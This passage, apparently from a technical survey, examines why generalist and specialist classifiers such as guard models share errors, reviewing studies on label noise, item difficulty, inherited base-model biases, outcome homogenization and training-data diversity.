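The calculation assumed that both models classify the mislabelled items correctly. A specialist often doesn't, because its training labels contain the same mistakes. In RVL-CDIP, Larson and Leach found errors in about 10.5% of the labels, and many followed a pattern. For example, 84% of the pages they moved from the letter category to another were memos. A specialist can learn such a pattern. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model they retrained, repeated the original wrong label on 75.8% of the 1,166 test pages with a corrected category and gave the correct label on 15.7%.

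The benchmark counts those repeated mistakes as correct answers. A generalist that classifies the same page correctly is marked wrong, so the two models appear to fail on different inputs when only the specialist has failed. When Larson and Leach removed every page with a wrong or doubtful label, accuracy rose by 3.1 to 6.8 percentage points for the generalists and by 2.3 to 4.1 for the specialists.

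Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found a larger difference after relabelling 31,250 ImageNet pictures. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a generalist from 2024, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while that of EVA-02, a specialist trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 90%. Part of GPT-4o's gain comes from more lenient scoring, since Kisel and colleagues accept any of the objects in a picture, and any answer for the 4.3% of pictures that show nothing from ImageNet's categories. The comparison is cleaner on the 1,894 pictures with a single new label that contradicts the old one, where GPT-4o was right on 38% and EVA-02 on 27%. Where the old and new labels agreed on a single object, EVA-02 was right on 96% and GPT-4o on 86%.

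Northcutt and colleagues had found a similar reversal among specialists. They compared 34 models on the ImageNet pictures with corrected labels. The model that ranked first by the original labels fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and the model that ranked last rose to first.

### Separating difficulty from a shared weakness

Even when the labels are correct, models can fail together because some inputs are harder than others, as in the earlier example of sarcastic posts. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 11 very different image models, including the generalist CLIP. Nearly all the models got the same 46.0% of ImageNet's validation pictures right and the same 11.5% wrong. When the researchers removed both groups, κ between models fell sharply, in many cases to near zero. They concluded that uneven difficulty had hidden real differences between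 the models.

This correction goes too far, because the models under comparison also defined which pictures were easy or hard. With only two models, removing every picture that both got right or both got wrong would leave only disagreements. Meding and colleagues also judged that label errors contributed little, but they relied on an algorithm to find those errors. Guo's human labels suggest that label errors contribute much more to the mistakes that every model makes, though they cannot explain the many pictures that every model gets right.

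A fairer method estimates each item's difficulty from models outside the pair. The evaluator runs, say, 20 other models, sorts the items into bands by how many of the 20 fail, and calculates the expected number of shared errors within each band. The worked example might then look like this:

| Difficulty band | Items | Errors by each model | Shared errors expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 14 | 0.3 |
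| Medium | 200 | 36 | 6.5 |
| Hard | 100 | 50 | 25.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 31.8 |

With these difficulty bands, independent models would usually share between about 25 and 38 errors. The 40 shared errors observed exceed this range, but the bands leave only about 8 of them unexplained. Those 8 may not reflect a shared weakness, because items within a band can differ in difficulty.

Mislabelled items usually end up in the hard band, since the outside models are marked wrong on them too. People therefore need to relabel the items that both models miss, without seeing the original label or the models' answers. In Guo's results, for example, 36 other models had an accuracy of 22% on pictures that at least 50 of the 66 specialists got wrong, but 44% on the 444 of those pictures whose labels both sets of human annotations confirmed.

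Relabelling only the shared misses would introduce its own bias. It can remove false evidence that the models are similar, but it cannot find cases where the specialist has learned a wrong label and the generalist has not. The evaluator should also relabel items that only one model misses and a random sample of those that both get right. In an expert review by Northcutt and colleagues, 16% of the ImageNet pictures their algorithm had not flagged still had a label problem, most often a second object that the label left out.

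The choice of outside models can change the result. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In their version, the probability that model j is right on item i is

$$p_{ij}=\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i),$$

where θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier items, a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. Subtracting this probability from the actual result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, leaves the part that ability and difficulty do not explain. The researchers then measured how strongly these leftovers correlate between models.

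Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty on two collections of multiple-choice results that Kim and colleagues had also used. This greatly reduced the correlations and turned some of them slightly negative. But when Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost unrelated. The correlations among them reappeared as models from other developers were added to the estimate. The same thing happened with 40 random forests, a simple type of classifier, trained to predict people's incomes. If difficulty is estimated only from similar models, a question they get wrong because of a shared weakness looks hard, and the adjustment hides that weakness.

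The outside group for a generalist and a specialist should therefore include both kinds of model, from several developers and with different base models. Even then, no group is neutral. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the items can explain away any pattern of shared errors. They advise evaluators to decide beforehand which differences between items count as difficulty, and to repeat the analysis under other reasonable choices. Disagreement among human annotators measures difficulty without relying on models, though different items may be hard for people and for models.

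Correcting for difficulty helps explain why two models fail together. But an operator who only wants to know how many harmful messages get past both models should leave out the correction, because a message that both miss gets through however hard it was to classify.

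## Failures a specialist inherits from its base model

A generalist and a specialist can also fail together because they share a base model. If Gemma 2 handles some kind of message badly, ShieldGemma, which Google fine-tuned from it, may do the same. A platform that runs both would then gain little from the second model on those messages. How likely this is depends on how much fine-tuning changes the base model.

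### How fine-tuning reuses features

A pretrained network turns each input x into a list of numbers, h(x), called its features. The classification layer that an engineer adds combines these numbers into a score,

$$s(x)=w\cdot h(x)+b,$$

and flags the input if the score is above zero. The weights w and the constant b start at arbitrary values, and training on labelled examples sets them. Methods differ in what else they train. Probing leaves the base model as it is and fits only w and b. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones. Full fine-tuning adjusts everything.

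A linear probe with weights w gives two inputs x and x′ scores that differ by w·(h(x) − h(x′)), where h(x) is the base model's features for x. If the base model gives a coded threat and a harmless joke almost the same features, the probe can separate them only with very large weights, which would also magnify irrelevant differences between other inputs. Full fine-tuning can separate the features, but only if the labelled examples include enough such cases, because training changes the parameters to reduce errors on those examples.

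A specialist can rely on a misleading cue even when its base model represents the right distinction. Suppose the base model's features represent swearing strongly and threats weakly, and 95% of the labelled threats contain swear words while few harmless messages do. A classifier built on these features can get most examples right by relying on swearing, and only the few exceptions train it to detect the threats themselves. It may miss politely worded threats. A generalist built on the same base may miss them too, if its answers also rely on swearing.

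On this account, inheritance should be strongest when the cue fits the training labels well, when it is easier to detect than the real target, and when there are few labelled examples.

### Swapping the base model

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) tested all three conditions on image classifiers in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained one base model to tell men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and three comparison models to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. They then fine-tuned each model to recognise 11 other attributes, using 1,024 pictures per attribute. They measured bias as the difference between the false alarm rates for women and for men.

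The gender-trained base produced more bias than any comparison base for four of the eleven attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Bias was more likely to carry over when the attribute was closely tied to gender in the fine-tuning pictures, and when it was harder to learn than gender. The effect disappeared with more data, at around 512 pictures for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

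Changing the mix of pictures in the fine-tuning data also reduced bias. In one case, shifting the link between gender and the attribute from 20% to 30%, where 50% would mean no link, cut the bias almost in half without hurting performance. However, Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer. In earlier work, biases persisted even though the fine-tuning data did not contain them, and they suggest this was because some layers were frozen. A specialist made by probing, which leaves the base model's layers frozen, may therefore keep biases that full fine-tuning would remove.

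Some of a language model's biases persist after it is trained as a specialist. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, specialists that learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on the same preferences with the same settings, then had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The researchers found the same difference in the base models before any preference training.

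The gap narrowed during training, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. In a further test, Qwen-based models still differed from both other groups after 100,000 pairs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for cognitive biases. When researchers swapped the instruction datasets used to fine-tune different language models, the models still grouped mainly by their pretraining.

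These experiments show that the base model can shape a specialist's behaviour when the training data is the same, but they do not measure shared errors. Preferring "love" to "freedom" is not a mistake, and equal gaps between women and men can come from different pictures.

### A language model and its fine-tuned version

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, came closer to the comparison that matters here, though with a model that is now old. They fine-tuned LLaMA-30B to choose which of two responses better followed an instruction, and compared it with the same base model without fine-tuning. The untuned model chose the response that was more predictable to it as text. In each of 69 tests, the fine-tuned model was trained on one kind of task and tested on another, such as programming problems followed by questions on American history.

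On the new tasks, the fine-tuned model matched the correct answer 66% of the time on average and its untuned version's answer 70% of the time. On a single task with two options, a model that is right 66% of the time could agree with an independent model at most 66% of the time, even if that other model were always right, so 70% agreement would mean that their errors were related. An average over 69 tests is weaker evidence of this, because some tasks may be hard for both versions. But within most tests, the fine-tuned model also did worse on the examples that its base model got wrong.

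These failures occurred because training on the first task had not led the classifier to use the right distinction, even though the base model could support it. When Clymer and colleagues instead trained models on the new kind of task, accuracy was close to 100% on most tests. In one test, the instruction mentioned a reward, such as $100, for disobeying it, and the fine-tuned model tended to prefer the disobedient response.

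The researchers first suspected that fine-tuning had taught the model to favour predictable text, since the better response in the training data was usually also the more predictable one. If so, the base and fine-tuned versions should have shared more errors when that shortcut worked better on the training task, but the correlation was weak, at 0.2. Fine-tuning may also pick up features more easily when they are common in pretraining text, but the evidence for this was also weak. The error overlap between the two versions grew with model size.

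The experiment shows that a specialist can repeat its base model's mistakes on kinds of input its training did not cover. It doesn't show that the shared base caused those mistakes, because Clymer and colleagues did not compare the fine-tuned model with an untuned model from a different base.

### Same data, different pretraining

Isolating the base model's effect requires specialists with the same training data, labels and accuracy but different base models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues built such a set for *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

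The 25 models had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data. For the largest size, on a task of judging summaries of Reddit posts, the average was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often disagreed about which of 16 new summaries was best:

| Size of reward model | Same choice, same pretraining run | Same choice, different runs |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 70% | 45% |
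| 770 million parameters | 65% | 39% |
| 3 billion parameters | 57% | 40% |

Models choosing at random would agree on a favourite about 6% of the time. Agreement is not an error, but reward models from the same pretraining run also tended to make the same overestimates. When one reward model picked the best of many summaries, others from its pretraining run rated that summary higher than models from other runs did.

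Combining reward models from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than combining models from the same run. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five reward models and used the result to pick the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model then compared each pick with a summary written without this selection. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five from the same pretraining run, and 90.0% with five from different runs. When a prompted language model judged instead, the two ways of combining models still differed on summaries, but not significantly on giving helpful answers. On a third task, checking summaries for factual consistency, they differed little.

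Even models from different pretraining runs shared some serious failures. After Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to score well with a group of such models, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers people had preferred in the training data. Training for factual consistency produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and every model in the group gave these summaries higher scores. The researchers suggest that all the models extrapolated in the same wrong way once the answers were far from anything in their training data. The models had different starting parameters but shared the same architecture, source of pretraining text and task data, so separate pretraining runs provide only limited diversity.

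Models with the same base don't always fail in the same way either. Even at the largest size, two reward models from the same run chose different summaries 43% of the time. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same task had similar test scores but varied widely on examples of a different kind.

### Failing the same people

Shared failures also matter when different organisations use similar systems. If every employer screens applicants with tools built from the same parts, one person may be wrongly rejected everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern outcome homogenization and measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the earlier worked example, both models fail on 4% of items, compared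 with an expected 1%, so the measure is 4.

They tested whether shared components raise this figure, starting with training data. Using census and credit records, they trained models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether someone has a job and whether they have health insurance. Models trained on one shared sample generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples from the same population. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so accuracy scores alone would not have revealed the difference. The difference shrank as the training sets grew.

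The results for shared base models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained one classifier for earrings and another for necklaces on CelebA photographs in three ways: from scratch, by probing the pretrained model CLIP, and by fine-tuning CLIP. The classifiers trained from scratch failed the same people most, followed by the probes and then the fine-tuned models. The researchers had expected the classifiers trained from scratch to fail the same people least, because those shared no pretrained model. They suggest that models trained only on CelebA pick up quirks of that dataset, while CLIP's much broader pretraining protects against this. If they are right, a common base can reduce shared failures compared with training from scratch on one small dataset.

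Their language experiment used the pretrained model RoBERTa and four datasets. Each dataset contained different texts, so the researchers could compare failures only by the gender mentioned in a text. The probes' failures were again more alike than those of the fine-tuned models. A method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged produced about as much homogenization as full fine-tuning, so the number of parameters two specialists share is a poor guide to how similar their failures will be.

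Systems with separate origins can also fail the same people. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Not all of these rejections are errors, since good rankings of the same applicants for the same job should largely agree. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that a failure by the most accurate deployed model raised by 37% the probability that every model failed the same user, compared with about 16% for a failure by the least accurate model. This difference would arise if some cases are harder than others, because a case that the best model gets wrong is likely to be hard for all of them.

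### What existing models can show

Studies of existing models cover many more systems, but their results have more possible explanations. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) fine-tuned eight pretrained image models on four image datasets, and eight language models on four text datasets. They measured each specialist's average error rate rather than whether specialists with the same base model made the same errors. They found that largely the same base models did well on every dataset. The VGG models, for example, had lower error rates than the ResNet models on all four image datasets. On text, the pattern held for three datasets about sentiment or emotion but was weaker for sorting news by topic.

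This shows that a weak base model tends to produce weak specialists. It cannot show whether two specialists from one base fail on the same inputs, because the specialists classified different datasets. In a separate test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the eight language models on the same financial news sentences and compared their errors sentence by sentence. The errors were widely correlated even though the base models were different. This could be because the models shared task data or because some sentences were difficult.

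Kim and colleagues also estimated how several characteristics of language models relate to how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In the larger collection of multiple-choice results, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. In the smaller collection, sharing a developer was associated with only 2.2 points more, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Choosing models from different developers may therefore do little to make two strong models' errors differ. But these are correlations, and they come from multiple-choice questions, not moderation.

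Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of probes whose language models came from the same family, such as Llama or Gemma, with pairs from different families. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint errors stayed about as common across families partly because some of the models in those pairs were less accurate. When the researchers compared only models of similar size, the difference in correlation was no longer statistically clear.

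The formula for joint errors shows why a lower error correlation may do so little to reduce the errors two models share. Suppose each model gets 10% of 1,000 items wrong. They share about 42 errors if the correlation is 0.36 and about 33 if it is 0.26. But if the second model is replaced with one from another family that gets 15% wrong, the two share about 43 errors even at a correlation of 0.26, slightly more than before the switch.

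Other comparisons also find substantial correlation between model families. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports average error correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them for 17 models that answer questions about pictures. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. These figures overstate what the models have in common, because the errors on each question are calculated by subtracting the same outcome from each model's forecast. For example, two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

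### Which comparisons isolate the base model

The table sets out what each of the main comparisons held fixed and what it measured.

| Study | What the compared models did or did not share | Same task data and labels | Similar accuracy | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Pretraining run | Yes | Yes | Choice of best answer |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Model family | Yes | Yes, in a narrower comparison | Errors on the same statements |
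| Christian and colleagues | Base model | Yes | Not controlled | Scores for words about values |
| Wang and Russakovsky | Base model | Yes | Not controlled | Gap in false alarms between women and men |
| Bommasani and colleagues, images | A base model or none | Same pictures, different labels | Adjusted for error rates | Failures on the same people |
| Clymer and colleagues | Fine-tuning | No | No | Errors on the same examples |
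| Kim and colleagues | Developer and architecture | No | Adjusted statistically | Same wrong answer |
| Li and colleagues | Base model | No | No | Average error rates |

Only the first two studies held data, labels and accuracy roughly fixed. Eisenstein and colleagues found that sharing a pretraining run had a clear effect, but mainly on which answers the models preferred. In the narrower comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, which left out families with only one model, average error rates were similar within and across families. The correlation was still lower across families, but the share of joint errors was 0.9 percentage points lower with one type of probe and no lower with the other. Models in a family do not all share an identical base, so this comparison may understate the effect of sharing one.

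None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to fine-tune two equally accurate specialists from different base models on the same data, then compare each one's misses with those of a generalist built on one of the two bases. If the generalist shared more misses with the specialist built on the same base, that base would be the likely cause.

### What to ask about a specialist's origin

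A deployer choosing a specialist to work beside a generalist should first ask which pretrained model, and which version of it, the specialist was built on. Knowing the supplier is not enough, because two companies can build on the same model. The question is especially important for guard models, which are specialists trained to flag unsafe prompts or responses, because developers often build them on the same language models that customers use as generalists. If the specialist and generalist share a base, the deployer has reason to test the pair more closely, but the evidence doesn't justify rejecting a more accurate specialist for that reason alone.

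The deployer should next establish how the developer adapted the base model and with how much data. A probe, or a model fine-tuned on a few hundred examples, is likely to keep more of the base model's habits than one whose weights were all retrained on many thousands. The deployer should also ask whether the examples include cases in which the obvious cue is misleading, such as polite threats and friendly swearing, and which kinds of harmful message are missing.

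Who labelled the training examples also matters. If the developer used the deployer's own generalist, the specialist may have learned that model's mistakes directly, even if it started from an unrelated base model.

The deployer can ask for the specialist's verdict on each harmful message in a test set, along with the verdicts of its base model used with a prompt, and compare both with the planned generalist's verdicts on the same messages. The test should include kinds of messages missing from the specialist's training, since Clymer and colleagues found repeated mistakes on unfamiliar tasks. Testing a second specialist of similar accuracy, built on a different base, would show whether changing the base reduces the number of harmful messages that both the specialist and the generalist miss.

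## How training data separates errors on images and under changed conditions

If a shared base model can make two classifiers fail on the same inputs, different training data might make their errors overlap less. Researchers have tested this mostly on images, because hundreds of published models have known accuracy on the same ImageNet pictures. Many of those models are now old, but the early studies separated the possible causes better than most later work has.

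### Different training at equal accuracy

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image models, using ResNet-50, a standard specialist trained on ImageNet's labels, as the baseline. Some of the other models differed from it only in their random starting parameters, and some in their training settings or architecture. A few were trained on the same images but with a different *objective*, the task a model learns to perform during training. The rest were trained on other, much larger datasets. Most comparisons used only models with 74–78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that differences in accuracy could not explain the results.

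They measured the share of pictures that exactly one of two models gets right. If that share is I and the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, the share that both get wrong is

$$p_{12}=\frac{p_1+p_2-I}{2}.$$

Because accuracy was nearly constant, a larger I means fewer shared errors. The value of I was smallest for pairs of models that differed only in their starting parameters and largest for pairs trained on different data. But the pairs with the largest I usually differed in both data and objective, so we can't tell from this result alone which mattered.

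The model trained most differently from ResNet-50 was ALIGN, which learned to match pictures from the web with their captions. To classify a picture, ALIGN compares it with the text of each category name and picks the closest match. It is a generalist when used this way, because its training includes no ImageNet labels. ResNet-50 scored 76.5% and ALIGN 75.5%, and together they reached 83.4%.

That figure also limits how many errors the two models can share. A combination is seldom right when both its models are wrong, so both were probably wrong on no more than about 17% of the pictures. The largest possible overlap would be 23.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 5.8%, so the models could still share far more errors than chance predicts.

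### Why confidence decides the answer

Each model assigns a probability to each category. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues rescaled these probabilities before combining the models, so that their confidence levels were comparable. When two models disagree, the combination usually gives the more confident model's answer, whether or not it is right.

Suppose a picture shows a teapot, and the combination averages the two models' probabilities. ALIGN gives "teapot" 0.80 and "coffeepot" 0.10, while ResNet-50 gives "teapot" 0.30 and "coffeepot" 0.50. The averages are 0.55 and 0.30, so the combination correctly answers "teapot". If ResNet-50 had instead given "teapot" 0.02 and "coffeepot" 0.95, the averages would be 0.41 and about 0.53, and the combination would wrongly answer "coffeepot".

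Combining models that disagree therefore improves accuracy only if the model that is right tends to be more confident. Two copies of ResNet-50 with different starting parameters were almost equally confident on pictures that only one of them got right. When ResNet-50 was compared with a version of CLIP, which is trained on pictures and captions, each model was clearly more confident on the pictures that it alone got right. The more the training methods differed, the more often the models disagreed, and the larger the share of disagreements that combining them resolved correctly.

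The CLIP model did better on human-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on nature. Models that differed only in architecture did not split by subject this way. The researchers suspect the split comes from CLIP's training pictures, which its developers collected separately and in a very different way. However, the CLIP model in this comparison was probably not a generalist, because the small CLIP model reached 75.7% with a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels but only 63.3% without one, which is outside the 74–78% range. If the researchers used the version with the trained layer, the split remained after some training on the task's labels.

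Adding even the weaker, zero-shot version to a ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. ALIGN brought a much larger gain, so the zero-shot version's different training did not fully make up for its lower accuracy.

### The same pictures with a different objective

A year earlier, Geirhos and colleagues had compared 24 networks trained with labels and eight pretrained without them, all on ImageNet. They found κ to be as high between the two groups as within each. The eight needed a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels before they could classify anything, so the study compared two kinds of specialist trained on the same images.

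Most networks in both groups also relied on texture. They tended to classify a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant as an elephant, whereas people go by shape. One family, SimCLR, handled some kinds of noise much better. It was unclear whether its objective or the altered pictures used in its training caused the improvement.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that errors diverged somewhat when only the objective changed, but they had only two models in that group and tested them on ordinary ImageNet pictures, not altered ones. Together, the two studies suggest that a new objective has a modest effect when the pictures stay the same.

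Errors differed more in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), which turned three image generators into classifiers. For two of them, the method starts by adding noise to the test picture x. The generator then tries to restore the picture once for each category, guided by a caption such as "A bad photo of a dog". The category that gives the closest restoration is the answer:

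$$\tilde y=\arg\min_{k}\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[w_t\,\lVert x-\tilde x(x_t,y_k,t)\rVert^2\right].$$

Here x_t is the picture with noise level t, x̃ is the restoration for category y_k, ε is the random noise, and w_t is the weight given to noise level t. The third generator directly gives the probability of a picture under each caption.

On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the generators made errors similar to people's, while the label-trained models made errors similar to one another's. Imagen, one of the generators, chose the shape over the texture 99% of the time, compared with 96% for people and 21% for ResNet-50.

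The generators differ from ResNet-50 in both data and objective. Jaini and colleagues partly separated the two by training a ResNet-50 to classify pictures with the kind of noise that the generators use. It chose shape 57% of the time, and 78% when the test pictures also had the noise. Its κ with people was 0.24 and 0.18 in those two tests, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.31 for Imagen. Training with noise can therefore explain much of the preference for shape, but not Imagen's closer match with human errors.

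The cues a generalist uses can also depend on its prompt. The same CLIP model classified images by shape 80% of the time with one caption template and 57% of the time with a set of 80 templates.

### Effective robustness

Isolating the effect of training data requires comparing models trained with the same objective on different images. The best evidence from such comparisons comes from research on *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use.

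Most models lose accuracy under a shift, and the loss is predictable. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on a familiar test against their accuracy on a shifted one, after a suitable rescaling, the points lie close to a straight line. *Effective robustness* is a model's height above that line:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}}(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)).$$

Here acc_in and acc_out are model f's accuracies on the familiar and the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) fits this line for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original. By this fit, a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet should score about 64% on ImageNetV2, so if it scores 67%, its effective robustness is 3 percentage points.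 A model with high effective robustness can still perform poorly overall, because the measure compares it only with models of similar accuracy on the familiar test.

Andreassen and colleagues took models pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million labelled pictures, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and tested them after every pass through the ImageNet data. Effective robustness rose, peaked and then declined. It had vanished on ImageNetV2 by the end of fine-tuning, but some remained on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints, and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and sculptures. Models trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

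As this happened, the models' accuracy kept rising on both the familiar and the shifted pictures, but they came to behave like other models of the same accuracy. The researchers tried to prevent this, for instance by continuing to train on the earlier data during fine-tuning. That preserved much of the models' skill on the old task but none of their effective robustness.

Andreassen and colleagues found that every ordinary ImageNet model in their comparison group misclassified the same 4.8% of the test pictures. The best JFT-pretrained model with effective robustness got 10% of these right, or 237 pictures from 198 categories, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. The researchers inspected the 237 pictures and saw no pattern.

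The 10% figure may understate the difference, because in Guo's audit, 61% of the pictures that every specialist failed on were mislabelled. If the same share were mislabelled here, and the 237 all had correct labels, those 237 would make up about a quarter of the correctly labelled pictures.

By the end of training, the JFT-pretrained model's pattern of right and wrong answers was again similar to that of ordinary ImageNet models. CLIP with a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels had almost no effective robustness, yet it still got an unusually large number of images right that more accurate models got wrong. A model can therefore lose its advantage under distribution shift and still make different errors, so measuring effective robustness is a poor substitute for counting shared errors.

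### Data, objective and labels

JFT pretraining uses labels, as ordinary ImageNet training does, so it changes the data but keeps the objective much the same. Andreassen and colleagues mapped the JFT-pretrained model's categories to ImageNet's and found that, without any fine-tuning, it matched CLIP's effective robustness, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. Training on captions, as CLIP does, is therefore not necessary for this robustness.

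| Comparison | Training pictures | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues: networks trained with and without labels | Same | Different | Errors as similar between the groups as within them |
| Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues: ResNet-50 and SimCLR-type models | Same | Different | Errors somewhat less similar than with a change of architecture |
| Andreassen and colleagues: JFT-pretrained and ordinary models | Different | Similar | Unusual correct answers and higher effective robustness, until fine-tuning ends |
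| Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues: ResNet-50 and ALIGN | Different | Different | 83.4% together, from 76.5% and 75.5% |
| Jaini and colleagues: image generators and label-trained models | Different | Different | Errors in separate groups |

On this evidence, training models on different data can make their errors differ even when the objective is the same, while changing the objective on the same images has much less effect. The objective may still add to the difference when the data also differ. Andreassen and colleagues think CLIP's training on captions may explain why its answers stayed unusual after its final layer was trained on ImageNet labels. None of these studies trained models with both objectives on both datasets and compared their errors image by image.

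A third possible cause is whether a model has used the task's own labels. Some evidence comes from 1,894 pictures whose ImageNet labels Kisel and colleagues overturned. Four models that had learned from the original labels were right on 27–29% of these pictures, while all but one of the models that had not used those labels were right on 34–39%. DINOv3, a network pretrained without labels, appeared in both groups. It was right on 36% when it matched pictures to category names, and on 27% when it copied the labels of the most similar ImageNet training pictures. The second version was much larger, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that using the labels was enough to introduce their mistakes.

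### Why pretraining helps with new conditions but not with biased examples

A specialist built on a broadly pretrained model has learned from two datasets, each with its own gaps and biases. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue that pretraining helps with conditions missing from the fine-tuning data but does not correct misleading patterns in that data.

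They begin with a simple classifier that gives an input x the score w·x. Training adjusts the weights w to reduce the loss

$$L(w)=\sum_{(x,y)}\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x}\right),$$

where y is 1 or −1. Each training step changes w by adding or subtracting multiples of the training inputs. Suppose those inputs never vary in some direction, as photographs taken by day never vary in how dark the night is. Training then cannot change the weights in that direction, so they keep their starting values. The final weights are

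$$\hat w=w^{*}+\mathrm{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\,w_{\text{init}}.$$

W is the space that the training inputs span, and w* lies within it and depends only on the training data. The second term is the part of the starting weights w_init that lies outside W. This part adds nothing to the score for an input inside W, so pretraining, which sets w_init, makes no difference there. But pretraining can make a large difference for an input that reaches outside W, such as a photograph taken at night.

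If a specialist model has seen 90% of its cats indoors and 90% of its dogs outdoors, it may learn to rely on the setting. A dog on a sofa is unusual for this model but not new, because its training data included some indoor dogs. The theory predicts that pretraining won't help on a test full of such dogs, but that it may help with cats and dogs at night if the training data had no night images.

The theorem covers only this simple classifier, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested full networks. In one experiment, they tinted ImageNet's training pictures so that the tint correlated with the category, then removed that correlation from the test pictures. Pretrained models had close to zero effective robustness. Pretraining helped substantially when the tint appeared only in the test pictures or when the test pictures were turned upside down. They also compared 55 pretrained and fine-tuned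 models with 78 trained from scratch. Some of the pretrained models were well above the line on sketches of ImageNet's categories, but none exceeded it by more than 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, which looks much like ImageNet.

This fits how effective robustness fades. In experiments by Andreassen and colleagues, the fully fine-tuned model lost its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but kept some on cartoons and odd viewpoints, which are rare in ImageNet's photographs. The theorem describes only the end of training, so it does not explain why effective robustness on ImageNetV2 appeared earlier in training.

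The two kinds of failure also affect different images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two remedies on satellite images from later years and from regions that were rare in the training data. The first was pretraining, and the second was retraining the final layer on equal numbers of images from each region. The two remedies corrected mostly different images, and using both corrected most of the images that either one corrected alone.

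Fine-tuning on a small set of examples without the bias can make a pretrained model more robust. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so models tend to miss blond men. Researchers took photographs of women and edited each one to change only the hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on just 64 pictures, including both originals and edits, made it more robust than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA. The improvement extended to men, although none of the 64 pictures showed a man. Models trained from scratch on the edited pictures needed many more of them to reach similar accuracy.

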